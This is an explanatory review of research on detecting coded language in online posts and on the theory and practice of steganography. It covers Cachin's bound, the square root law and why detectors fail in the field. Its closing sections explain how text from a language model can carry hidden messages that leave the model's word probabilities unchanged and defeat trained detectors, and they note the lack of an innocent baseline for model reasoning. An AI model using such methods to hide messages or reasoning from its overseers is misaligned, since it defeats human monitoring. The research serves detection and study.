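Zhu and colleagues tested their software on nearly 1.3 million Reddit posts related to drugs and online black markets. Five of its ten top-ranked words were on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang. When checked against similar lists, four of the top ten were correct for posts about weapons and seven for posts about sex. The true precision is probably somewhat higher, because the drug list was incomplete and some of the supposed mistakes, such as "md", were real slang. Cantreader got none of its top ten right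 on the drug posts. Zhu and colleagues say they could not reproduce its published results, even after contacting its makers several times.

The program was worse at identifying what code words meant than at finding them, even though the researchers tested it only on words it had correctly found. Its first choice among 33 drugs was right for 20% of the code words, compared with about 3% for guessing. For weapons and sex, which had fewer meanings to choose from, it was right for 33% and 32%. As in the invented example, the main problem is that people write about different drugs in much the same way.

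Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification*, tried to get more information from the code word itself. For example, weed is a plant, like marijuana, and "coke" sounds like the start of "cocaine". Their system used text and computer-generated pronunciations, plus pictures for the drug and weapon terms. It identified 32% of the drug terms, 48% of the weapon terms and 50% of the sexual terms. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, identified 33% of the drug terms but only 17% of the weapon terms.

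### Ignoring the word

Banning a word works only until people replace it. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) therefore presents JEDIS, a system that identifies coded drug words mainly from the rest of the sentence. To build it, Song, Jang and colleagues collected forum sentences containing any of 46 plain drug names, hid the names, and trained a version of BERT to recognise gaps that had held a drug. For contrast, they also hid other nouns, some from the same sentences and some from sentences that mentioned no listed drug. Some contexts fit both drugs and ordinary words. For example, "Oh boy do I love ___" could end in "ketamine" or "Fridays", so a smaller part of the system also uses the word itself.

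Song and colleagues asked two specialists to mark every drug term in 1,000 Reddit sentences, none of which contained any of the 46 names. They then ran several methods on those sentences:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Different terms found, out of 178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantreader (Yuan and colleagues) | 78% | 19% | 17 |
| Filling in the blank (Zhu and colleagues) | 59% | 26% | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini with detailed instructions | 43% | 79% | 129 |
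| JEDIS (Song and colleagues) | 67% | 62% | 101 |

Cantreader's recall was 77% when its makers, Yuan and colleagues, tested it, but only 19% in this test. The drop is partly because they counted words on a list, whereas this test counted individual uses in randomly chosen sentences and considered only Cantreader's 120 highest-ranked words. Cantreader also made basic mistakes, such as flagging the misspellings "comfused" and "niceeeeee" because they were rare elsewhere. The fill-in-the-blank method could propose only words in BERT's fixed vocabulary. It missed "valium" and suggested "met", which was probably a fragment of "meth".

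JEDIS had the best balance of precision and recall, although a third of the words it flagged were wrong. Many of its mistakes were legal substances such as alcohol and caffeine, which people discuss in much the same way as illegal drugs. It also depends heavily on its starting list. Cutting the list to 23 names lowered recall from 62% to 34%. A moderator who wanted to find code words for weapons would need a new list and would have to retrain JEDIS.

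### Large language models and words they already know

Many recent tests give the language model the word to check. In one task in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), the model gets an expression and its coded meaning and has to pick out the sentences that use it that way. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, searches posts for words in a slang glossary and then asks a model whether each word has its slang meaning there, so the model never checks a code word that isn't in the glossary.

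Models can be good at working out what a code word means when they are given the word. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested them on the vocabulary of Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote definitions, and experts marked them. When the model was given only the word and a general description of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions for Incels were correct. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, 90.3% were correct. For Stormfront, the figure with ten posts was 73.5%.

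These results are far better than the 20% to 50% from systems that had to choose a meaning from a fixed list, but the tasks differ. Llama's training data probably included many of the Incels words, since the model could define nearly half of them without seeing them in use. It might do worse on newly invented code words.

Deciding which words belonged to a forum's own vocabulary was harder for the models than their definitions suggest. De Kock and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The best model scored 80.0 out of 100 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. The Incels score fell to 71.0 when words built from a few familiar parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", were excluded. Adding example posts helped with definitions, but here it mostly made the models label more words as forum vocabulary, which raised recall and lowered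 precision.

Newer models face the same trade-off. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) gave models Chinese customer reviews and asked whether each contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. A much smaller Qwen model had the highest precision.

### Finding unknown dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds harmless to the public but carries a second message, often a political one, for a particular audience. For example, a petition to remove "dual citizens" from the American government may be aimed at Jews, whom antisemites accuse of being loyal to Israel. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could discover dog whistles by giving each system a fifth of the known ones in a corpus and asking it to find the rest.

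The older methods, including filling in the blank, scored below 6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall and gives precision more weight. The researchers then built EarShot, which turns every post into a vector and finds the posts closest to those containing a known dog whistle. In one version, a language model then reads these posts and lists any dog whistles. In another, a classifier first removes posts that don't look hateful, and a simple program extracts keywords from the rest.

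On Reddit posts that each contained a dog whistle, the language-model version found 56% of the missing expressions, and 20% of its suggestions were correct. On seven million tweets, most of which had no dog whistle, the best language model found 60% of the missing expressions, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. The keyword version found only 1.5%, and about 10% of its suggestions were correct.

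Some of the suggestions counted as wrong may have been real dog whistles missing from the reference list. The language models were also small, so a leading model today would probably do better. But Sasse and colleagues had made the task easier by including a million tweets with known dog whistles, one in seven of the total. The proportion would be much lower in ordinary traffic, which would reduce the precision.

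### Which step fails first?

Detection usually fails first on common words that have a coded second meaning. Suppose people on the drug forum use "mango" for the fruit nine times as often as for a drug. If the program adds both uses together, the word's similarity between the two forums rises from 0.20 to 0.99, the same as for "lemon". This is why the simplest vector method in Song and colleagues' test missed "weed", "speed" and "crack". EarShot also missed "Federal Reserve" and "New York Elite", which people often use with no hidden meaning.

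Software that fails to separate a word's in-group meaning from its ordinary one can also define the word badly. De Kock and colleagues asked a model for the in-group meaning of "apache", which refers to a meme mocking transgender people. All ten example posts happened to be about helicopters, so they didn't help the model.

Acronyms are harder to decipher than to spot. A reader can see that "KLASP" in a Stormfront post is not an ordinary word, but can't tell from the surrounding text that it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama 3.3 incorrectly expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount".

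Rare and new words are hard to handle at both steps because the software has few examples to learn from. Yuan and colleagues counted about 25 new code words a month on one hacking forum, and a new word would need time to appear in the 20 contexts that Cantreader requires. EarShot mostly found older, better-known expressions and missed "jogger", which became a racist code word after Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, was killed while out running in 2020.

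Methods that use context should be less affected when people replace an exposed code word. If sellers switch from "mango" to "kettle", "two grams of kettle" still looks like a drug sale. A list of the ways people disguise words should also stay useful longer than a list of the words. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) put such a list into the instructions for three language models and tested the models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. All three detected coded language better with this list than with no list or with any of four earlier ones. The unchanged list also gave the best results on 800 Chinese reviews.

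To escape a detector that reads the context, people would have to change the rest of the sentence too. Zhu and colleagues expect that this would often make the message unintelligible to its intended readers. They couldn't test this because they had no posts from people known to be choosing their words only to avoid detection. They point out that "pot" may simply be the normal word on a drug forum, where someone who kept writing "marijuana" might look like an undercover police officer.

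## How detectable is a hidden message in principle?

Even if today's programs are bad at finding code words, someone may build a better one. To learn what no program could do, researchers study a simplified situation in which they can reason about every possible detector at once.

### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described that situation in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden, often called Eve, reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. A cipher would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in ordinary-looking letters about food and family. Eve wins if she detects the hidden message, even if she can't read it.

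According to *On the limits of steganography*, Simmons used the story as a ruse to get academics to pay attention to a set of real problems. The article assumes, as most later work does, that Eve knows how Alice and Bob hide their messages and lacks only their secret key. Otherwise their safety would depend on her never thinking of their method. The article also repeats a story that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks of cabinet papers, had word processors programmed to encode each minister's identity in the spacing between words. A minister who heard about this could have checked for it by measuring the spaces.

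### Measuring the difference between two kinds of letter

In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) treats Eve's task as deciding whether Alice wrote the letter innocently or hid a message in it. Innocent letters come from one probability distribution and letters with hidden messages from another. If the two distributions are far apart, Eve can easily decide. Cachin measures how far apart they are with relative entropy.

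Suppose half of Alice's innocent letters mention rain, but three-quarters of her coded ones do. For each kind of letter, we divide its probability among innocent letters by its probability among coded ones, then take the base-2 logarithm. For a letter that mentions rain, the ratio is ½ ÷ ¾, or about 0.67, and its logarithm is about −0.58. For a letter that doesn't, the ratio is ½ ÷ ¼, or 2, and its logarithm is 1. The relative entropy is the average of these logarithms over innocent letters. Since half of those mention rain, it is ½ × (−0.58) + ½ × 1, or about 0.21 bits.

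In general, if C(x) is the probability that an innocent letter reads x, and S(x) is the probability that a coded letter reads x, the relative entropy is

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible letters. One bit corresponds to evidence that doubles the odds. The relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It isn't quite a distance, because it depends on which distribution comes first. Averaging over coded letters instead, with the fractions turned upside down, gives 0.19 bits in the rain example.

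### How often Eve must fail

Cachin's bound uses the relative entropy to limit how well any detector can perform. However complicated Eve's method is, she sorts each letter into one of two piles, flagged or passed. Sorting can't add information, and it can lose some because very different letters may land in the same pile. The relative entropy between ordinary letters and those with hidden messages therefore can't be greater after sorting than before.

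Call the probability of a false alarm α and the probability of a miss β. An innocent letter lands in the flagged pile with probability α and in the passed pile with probability 1 − α. For a coded letter, the probabilities are 1 − β and β. If the letters differ by ε bits, then

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε.

Suppose Eve never punishes innocent prisoners, so α is 0. The first term disappears and the second becomes log₂(1/β). Then log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, which means β is at least 2^(−ε). If ε is 0.1 bits, Eve must miss at least 93% of the coded letters, whatever method she uses. The minimum falls to 50% at 1 bit and about 0.1% at 10 bits.

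Tolerating some false alarms helps her, but not by much. At ε = 0.1, if she flags 5% of innocent letters, then under the inequality she can catch at most about 17% of the coded ones, compared with 5% if she flagged letters at random.

The bound is the best Eve could do, and she may do worse. In the rain example, 2 to the power −0.21 is about 0.87, so she could catch at most 13% of the coded letters without a false alarm. In fact she can't catch any that way, because innocent letters sometimes mention rain and sometimes don't, so neither kind proves guilt. She could reach the limit if the code occasionally forced Alice to write something she otherwise never would. For example, if 7% of her coded letters contained a sentence that never appears in innocent ones, and the rest followed the innocent pattern exactly, the difference would be about 0.1 bits and Eve would catch only that 7%.

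When ε is 0, coded and innocent letters have the same distribution, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. Any detector then flags the same share of both, so Eve can do no better by reading the letter than by guessing without it, even with a faster computer or a better program.

Perfect security only means that messages with hidden content match what Eve accepts as innocent. Cachin gives the example of the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, used only once. The result is indistinguishable from random bits, so it would be perfectly secure if prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but no warden would allow that. The strength of a security proof therefore depends on how accurately it describes ordinary letters.

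Information from outside the letter can also give Alice away. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an innocent Alice mentions rain whenever it is raining and never otherwise. Her code also makes her mention rain in half of her letters, but regardless of the weather. Eve can't detect the code from the letters alone. If she can also see the weather, she can catch the half of the coded letters that get it wrong. Cachin accounts for such outside information by calculating the relative entropy separately for each state of the weather and averaging the results. In this example, the relative entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit.

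Alice also risks more the longer she keeps writing. If she hides something in every letter and the letters are independent, their relative entropies add up. A hundred letters at 0.1 bits each make 10 bits, and the share that Eve must miss drops from 93% of single letters to 0.1% of hundred-letter series. Stein's lemma, a standard result, shows that Eve can nearly match this limit in the long run if she tolerates a small, fixed rate of false alarms. The miss rate of her best detector then falls exponentially with the number of letters, at a speed set by the relative entropy of a single letter.

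### When Eve has limited computing power

Cachin's bound applies even to a warden with unlimited time and computing power. A real warden has limited amounts of both, so Alice's coded letters can differ from innocent ones and still escape detection, as long as finding the difference would take an impractical amount of computing. Cryptographers call two distributions computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell their samples apart appreciably better than by guessing.

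In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn used this standard to prove that if one-way functions exist, people can hide messages so that no efficient detector can find them. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers, which is quick, although nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

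Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them. Under the theorem, an efficient detector that worked against every way of hiding messages would mean that one-way functions don't exist. This rules out a universal detector about as firmly as cryptography rules out anything, but a detector for one particular method, or for careless users, remains possible.

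The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to share a secret key, agreed on before Eve started reading their letters. Von Ahn and Hopper later removed this requirement in *Public-Key Steganography* (2004), using the kind of cryptography that lets strangers exchange encrypted messages over the internet. Their version works only against a warden with limited computing power, because hiding messages from a warden with unlimited computing power is impossible without a shared secret.

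The letters must also contain enough randomness. If the prison allows only a printed card that reads "I am well", Alice can't hide anything in the wording. If she ticks one of four boxes on the card, and an innocent prisoner would be equally likely to tick any of them, she can hide at most two bits, because the choice has only two bits of randomness.

Alice must also be able to sample from the distribution of innocent letters, given everything she has already written. This condition is the hardest to meet in practice. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich write in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* that real systems often fail because their designers wrongly assume they can sample innocent messages properly. They show that knowing too little about the earlier messages can be catastrophic. For example, Eve will notice if Alice passes on greetings from her mother after writing last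 month that her mother had died, even if such greetings are typical of prisoners' letters in general.

Hopper and colleagues also considered a warden who interferes with the letters, for instance by crossing out harmless-looking sentences in case they hide something. They proved that hidden messages can survive this too, under the same assumption, but they did not show that Alice could send very much. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, remarks that their approach needs a lot of work from the sender and that the payload, the amount of hidden information, would have to be very small.

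### Why a longer cover holds proportionally less

Most people who hide messages don't have a perfect system, so they need to know how much they can hide before someone is likely to notice. In 1996, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, suspected that a letter twice as long could safely hold less than twice as much. Filler's dissertation on the subject quotes his reasoning that a warden with more text can better estimate its statistics, so the sender must alter a smaller share of it. Anderson added that this rate "might even tend to zero."

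In 2005, Andrew Ker of Oxford University conjectured that the amount people can safely hide grows as the square root of the space they have to hide it in. He first proved a version of this, now known as the square root law, in 2006.

Suppose Alice's letters contain n places where she could write either "though" or "although". When she writes innocently, she chooses "though" 60% of the time, independently in each place. To send a message, she encrypts it and uses the encrypted bits to choose the word in a fraction γ of the places, which Bob can find with their shared key. The encrypted bits are evenly split between ones and zeros, so "though" appears in only 50% of those places.

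With 10,000 places and γ at 2%, Alice can hide 200 bits. Eve doesn't know which places carry the message, so she counts them all. She would expect 6,000 uses of "though" from an innocent Alice and 5,980 from one who is hiding a message. But an innocent Alice's count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 49, so a shortfall of 20 is well within the normal range.

Suppose Alice has a million places and still uses 2% of them. That is far more than a prisoner could fill, but a photograph can easily have a million pixels. The expected shortfall is a hundred times larger, at 2,000. The standard deviation is only ten times larger, at 490, because chance variations in opposite directions partly cancel out. The shortfall is now about four standard deviations, so Eve is very unlikely to miss it.

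To be as safe as before, Alice has to bring the shortfall back down to 0.4 standard deviations, or 200 words. She can then use only 0.2% of the places, which gives her 2,000 bits, 10 times as many as before in a cover 100 times longer.

| Places in the cover | Share used | Hidden bits | Expected shortfall | Standard deviation | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20 | 49 | 0.12 bits |
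| 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 490 | 12 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 200 | 490 | 0.12 bits |

The last column comes from a formula that Filler derives for this model. Let p be the share of "though" in innocent writing (here 0.6) and q its share in the places that hold the message (here 0.5). For small γ, the relative entropy is approximately

nγ²(p − q)² / [2p(1 − p)],

which one divides by 0.69 to convert to bits. The important part is nγ². Each "although" is slight evidence that Alice is hiding something, and each "though" is slight evidence that she isn't. In innocent writing the two almost cancel out, and what remains is proportional to γ² rather than γ. If Alice uses half as large a share of the places, she gives Eve only a quarter as much evidence.

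To keep the risk constant, Alice must keep nγ² constant, so γ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The number of places she uses is nγ, so it grows in proportion to √n.

The proof of the law has two halves. If γ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, Eve can make both her false alarms and her misses as rare as she likes by waiting for a long enough cover. Proving this requires only one detector that works, and a detector that counts words does. If γ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the relative entropy falls towards zero, and Cachin's bound guarantees that every possible detector fails. If γ shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/√n, the relative entropy settles at a constant that depends on how much Alice hides.

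Alice can't avoid the square root law by writing many short letters instead of a long one. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker considered a sender who spreads a message over many covers and a warden who combines the evidence from all of them. The safe payload again grew only as the square root of the number of covers. He also found, to his surprise, that in many situations the sender should leave some covers untouched. In 2010, he knew of no good general method for combining the evidence.

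### How far the proof reaches

The example assumes that Alice's choices are independent, which is seldom true of real covers. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and the words in a sentence depend on each other. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the law for covers that form a Markov chain, in which each element depends on the one before it. The proof assumes that the pattern of dependence is the same throughout the cover, that the sender alters each element independently of the others, and that the system isn't perfectly secure. Under these conditions, hiding a message must change how often at least one pair of neighbouring values occurs, and Eve can count that pair.

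Letters don't fit this model well either. A remark at the end of a letter may refer to something in the first line, and a model in which each word depends only on the previous one can't represent that. Ker conjectured that the law also holds for a much wider class of covers, as long as the influence of one element on another fades quickly with distance.

The proof also gives Eve an unrealistic advantage by assuming that she knows the exact distribution of innocent covers. Filler argues that the law applies even if she knows less than this, as long as she can build a detector that does better than chance.

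Experiments with real pictures support the law even though the pictures don't satisfy its assumptions. Filler describes a test on JPEG images in which researchers hid messages with one well-known method and found the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate at a fixed level. The payload grew as image size to the power 0.532 at a 10% error rate and 0.535 at 25%. The law predicts 0.5, while a payload proportional to image size would give 1. The largest images were over ten times the size of the smallest, so this is good evidence for that method and detector, but it doesn't show that a better detector would follow the same pattern.

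Strictly speaking, the law limits how many changes Alice can make, and each change can carry more than one bit. If she alters one word out of 1,024, Bob can learn up to ten bits from that word's position. With the best possible coding, the payload grows roughly as √n times the logarithm of n. In the example, a cover 100 times longer would then hold about 15 times as much instead of 10, which is still a smaller share of the cover.

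Alice and Bob also need a long enough key. They use it to agree on which places hold the message, and a short key allows only a limited number of arrangements, so an Eve with unlimited computing power could try each one. Ker showed that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload for the square root law to hold. With a shorter key, Eve can detect payloads that would otherwise have been safe.

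Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, considers the law a robust rule of thumb for how much an imperfect system can hide, but as a theorem it holds only under the assumptions of the proof used. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia*, extended the theory to a model of pictures and sound with more complicated dependencies, and reached a limit that agrees with the square root law. But they also wrongly describe the law as valid for any method of hiding messages.

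### How a sender can escape the law

The law depends on a mismatch between innocent and coded text, which in the example is 60% versus 50%. If Alice knows that she normally writes "though" 60% of the time, she can make the coded text use it at the same rate. Then p − q and the relative entropy are both zero, however many places she uses, and Eve can't detect the message by counting.

Alice can now use every place. A choice with odds of 60 to 40 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, the most it can carry without changing its distribution. Her 10,000 places can hold about 9,700 bits instead of 200, and a million places can hold about 970,000 instead of 2,000. The payload is now proportional to n, so a cover 100 times longer holds 100 times as much.

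Only exact knowledge of the cover removes the square root limit. Suppose Alice believes she writes "though" 59% of the time and uses every place. Over 10,000 places the shortfall is 100 words, or two standard deviations, which might pass as chance. Over a million places it is 10,000 words, or 20 standard deviations. She can stay safe by using fewer places, and since her mismatch is now a tenth of what it was, she can use ten times as many as before. But that number still grows only as √n. Better knowledge of the cover raises only the multiplier, which Ker and Filler call the root rate.

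Alice doesn't always need to know the whole distribution, though. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a perfectly secure system for Markov covers that requires her to know only an upper limit on how many earlier elements each element depends on. Some features of a sequence are equally likely whatever the unknown proportions are, and a sender who varies only those features leaves no statistical trace. This is compatible with the square root law, which Filler and colleagues proved for the simplest Markov covers, because their proof assumes that the sender alters each element independently, and a perfect system doesn't have to work that way. How much Alice can hide therefore depends on her method as well as on the cover.

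Alice can also hide more when Eve doesn't know exactly how noisy the line is. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) studied a case where Alice either stays silent or transmits over a noisy line, while Eve listens on a noisier one. When everyone knew the exact noise level, Alice could hide an amount proportional to √n. When everyone knew only that the noise lay within a certain range, she could hide an amount proportional to n.

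The same thing can happen with letters. Suppose Eve knows only that Alice's normal rate for "though" is between 55% and 65%. If Alice uses a tenth of her places and her rate falls from 60% to 59%, Eve can measure the 59% more precisely by reading more letters, but she still won't know whether it is unusual, because she doesn't know Alice's normal rate precisely enough.

Eve needs a collection of letters that she knows are innocent. With 10,000 innocent choices, she could estimate Alice's normal rate to within about half a percentage point. She might then notice a drop of one point, but she couldn't detect a drop of 0.2 points however many suspect letters she read, because the size of the innocent collection limits her precision. Researchers have no such collection for model reasoning.

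### Which case is realistic?

Researchers disagree about which of these situations resembles the real world. Che and colleagues advise taking square root results "with a pinch of salt", since the payload can grow in proportion to n in other well-founded models. They attribute the difference mainly to disagreement over what counts as a realistic way to hide messages.

Filler and colleagues think perfect systems will probably never exist for complicated covers such as photographs and recordings, because neither side knows the cover distribution exactly. Ker asks how anyone could know that a real system was perfect. If no detector has caught it so far, it may be perfect, or nobody may have tried the right detector.

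Filler's dissertation supports this view by arguing that a system that perfectly reproduces one statistical model of a cover will probably fail against a warden who uses a richer one. For example, Alice may get the overall rate of "though" exactly right at 60%, without realising that she normally writes "although" at the start of a sentence. Eve can detect this by counting the start of sentences separately from other positions. Alice would then have to match that pattern too, and any others Eve checked later. This argument is hard to answer for letters and photographs, because they come from people and the physical world, and nobody can write down their complete distribution.

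This argument is much weaker when a known random process produces the cover. Filler accepts that a perfect system is always possible if the sender fully understands the source. For example, someone who hides a message in the results of a fair lottery machine knows the exact probabilities. Text that a language model generates is more like the lottery results than a photograph, since the model computes a probability for every token it might write next.

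## Why do detectors of hidden messages do worse in the field?

Cachin's bound limits even the best possible detector. Actual detectors fall well short of the best possible, and they usually do worse in the field than in the laboratory. A typical laboratory test offers three advantages, all of which an investigator may lack: half the items contain hidden messages, the items without messages resemble the detector's training examples, and the researchers know the hiding method.

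### Most items are innocent

Suppose one item in 100,000 is coded, and a detector flags 99% of coded items and 1% of innocent ones. Among a million items, it would flag about 10 coded ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged item in a thousand would be coded. In a laboratory test with 1,000 coded and 1,000 innocent items, 99% of the items it flagged would be coded.

If r is the share of items that are coded, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

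rh / [rh + (1 − r)f].

When r is tiny, this is close to rh/f. Raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% therefore makes almost no difference, while halving the false alarm rate nearly doubles the share of flags that are right. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 items known to be innocent, with no false alarms among them.

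An investigator could pass the flagged items to a second detector. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 10 coded items and 100 innocent ones would remain flagged. But two detectors that look for similar traces tend to make the same mistakes, so a different kind of second check is better.

Provos and Honeyman (2001) wrote *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* after press reports that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. They downloaded more than two million pictures linked to eBay auctions and looked for traces of three freely available hiding programs. These programs overwrite the last binary digit of many numbers in a picture file, which can turn a 2 into a 3 or a 3 into a 2. A picture with no hidden message might have many more 2s than 3s. An encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, so hiding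 one makes the counts of 2s and 3s more equal, which is what the detector tested for.

The detector flagged about 17,000 pictures, or nearly 1%. For about 15,000 of them, the suspected program was JPHide, and Provos and Honeyman tried to guess the passwords using a large dictionary and about 60 computers. A correct guess would reveal a recognisable header in front of the message. The search found the test pictures they had added with known passwords, but it confirmed no other hidden messages. According to LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography*, they then checked a million pictures from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The detector flagged about 20,000, and they tried 1.8 million words and phrases as passwords but again found no hidden messages.

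Provos and Honeyman thought the most likely explanation was that nobody was using steganography on the internet to any significant extent. The eBay search is good evidence against widespread use of JPHide, but it could have missed rare use. In their tests, the detector missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide messages, and they cite a study in which nearly a quarter of passwords were guessable. If those figures held for eBay, 100 pictures with JPHide messages should have led to between 10 and 21 confirmed finds. Ten such pictures would have led to only one or two, and could easily have led to none by chance. The search also couldn't find messages hidden by methods that leave different traces.

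Investigators still lacked a good estimate of r many years later. *StegoAppDB* (2019), which describes a collection of pictures for testing detectors, notes that nobody knew how often steganography occurred in forensic casework. Without that figure, an examiner can't calculate how likely a flagged picture is to contain a message.

### The innocent items look different

Before the eBay search, Provos and Honeyman had tested their detector on about 1,500 pictures taken with one digital camera, and it raised no false alarms. It would have flagged about 13 of them at the rate it flagged eBay pictures. They noted that many pictures on the web had much lower quality than the ones they had used to calibrate the detector.

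Detectors of hidden messages do worse in the field when the innocent items they are used on differ from those they were trained on, a problem researchers call cover-source mismatch. In photographs, a hidden message leaves tiny variations that resemble camera noise. That noise also changes with the camera's sensor, the software that sharpens or smooths the picture, and the compression of the file. A detector can therefore mistake an unfamiliar camera's noise for a hidden message, or miss a message hidden in that noise.

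In *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of accuracy on photographs by three Flickr users, each with a different make of camera. They hid messages in half of the test pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training and testing used the same hiding method and relative message size.

| Training pictures | Sony user | Nikon user | Canon user |
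|---|---|---|---|
| The same user's photographs | 92% | 79% | 81% |
| Research photographs with the same compression | 54% | 64% | 50% |
| A mixture of research photographs processed in eight ways | 61% | 70% | 52% |
| Research photographs adapted to resemble the user's | 74% | 62% | 56% |

Changing only the source of the training pictures reduced the detector to guessing for the Canon user. The last row shows the researchers' remedy, which uses up to 500 of the user's pictures to learn a filter that gives the research photographs similar noise. It can be used without knowing which of the user's pictures contain messages, and it was designed to work even if none do, because, as Abecidan and colleagues point out, most users are innocent. It helped a lot with the Sony pictures, slightly with the Canon ones and not at all with the Nikon ones.

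A message is also much easier to detect in a picture of clear sky than in one of gravel or leaves, where the pixels already vary irregularly. In *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) therefore cropped large photographs so that the smaller versions had the same mix of good and bad hiding places. They then used the square root law to choose message sizes that should have made the messages equally easy to detect in small and large pictures. Detectors trained separately for each size were right 69% of the time on the small pictures but only 62% on the large ones. The messages in the large pictures were smaller than they needed to be, and Planolles and colleagues conclude that some of the law's assumptions didn't hold.

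They also found that a change in picture size can alter the kind of mistakes a detector makes. One detector, trained on pictures 512 pixels wide, wrongly flagged 29% of innocent pictures that were 256 pixels wide, but only 16% of those that were 1,024 pixels wide. It missed 19% of the pictures with hidden messages at the smaller size and 31% at the larger. Its overall accuracy was about the same at both sizes, so the change could not be seen from accuracy alone. This matters when almost everything is innocent, because the number of false alarms then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, which may differ from the one measured in the laboratory.

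### The hiding method is unknown

A detector can also fail because the sender uses a hiding method it wasn't trained on, or hides a shorter message. *StegoAppDB* reports that three ready-made detection packages could not reliably find messages hidden with recent methods. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the best solution may be a detector that recognises unfamiliar material and gives no verdict on it. That would prevent some mistakes, but it would leave the investigator without an answer in new cases.

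The choice of method for hiding a message matters a great deal in text written by a language model. Suppose the model gives "tea" a 50% chance of being the next word, "coffee" 30% and "juice" 20%. An older method, Huffman coding, gives likely words shorter codes, such as 0 for "tea", 10 for "coffee" and 11 for "juice". The sender encrypts the message and picks the words whose codes match its bits. Each encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so "coffee" and "juice" each appear 25% of the time. The relative entropy is only about 0.015 bits for this choice, but a hundred similar choices would add up to about 1.5 bits.

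Newer methods can avoid this distortion. A model normally picks a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It might pick "tea" if the number is below 0.5, "coffee" if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and "juice" otherwise. Roughly, the sender replaces the random number with the encrypted message, which looks just as random, so each word keeps its usual probability. A receiver with the same model who sees "juice" knows the number was at least 0.8, so the encrypted message starts with the binary digits 11.

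*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) tested a method of this kind with text from three language models. Trained detectors were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and three human judges also struggled to tell the texts apart. The proof that the method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged is stronger evidence of security, because it means the relative entropy between the method's output and the model's ordinary writing is zero.

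Other recent results look better for the detectors. In *REED*, Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one of three kinds of text (news, tweets or film reviews) and tested them on another. Two existing detectors had average accuracies between 53% and 75%, depending on the hiding method. The researchers then measured the average difference between the detector's internal representations of the new texts and the training texts, and subtracted it before the detector made its decision. This correction raised the averages to between 66% and 75%.

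Even these modest figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work in the field. People wrote the innocent texts, while language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, generated the ones with hidden messages. One of the hiding methods, iMEC, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, yet the two original detectors were right about 64% and 65% of the time on its output. They were probably detecting machine writing rather than the hidden message, which wouldn't help if the innocent texts came from the same model.

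The correction will probably also work less well when almost all the new texts are innocent. Lei and colleagues followed a test procedure with equal numbers of innocent and coded texts. If the new texts were all innocent, subtracting the average difference would move them towards the midpoint between the innocent and coded training texts, which would probably cause more false alarms.

The detectors in this test were also trained on examples of the hiding method it used. An unfamiliar method or source model could reduce their accuracy further. Even programs that only distinguish AI writing from human writing tend to do worse on text from model families that weren't in their training data.

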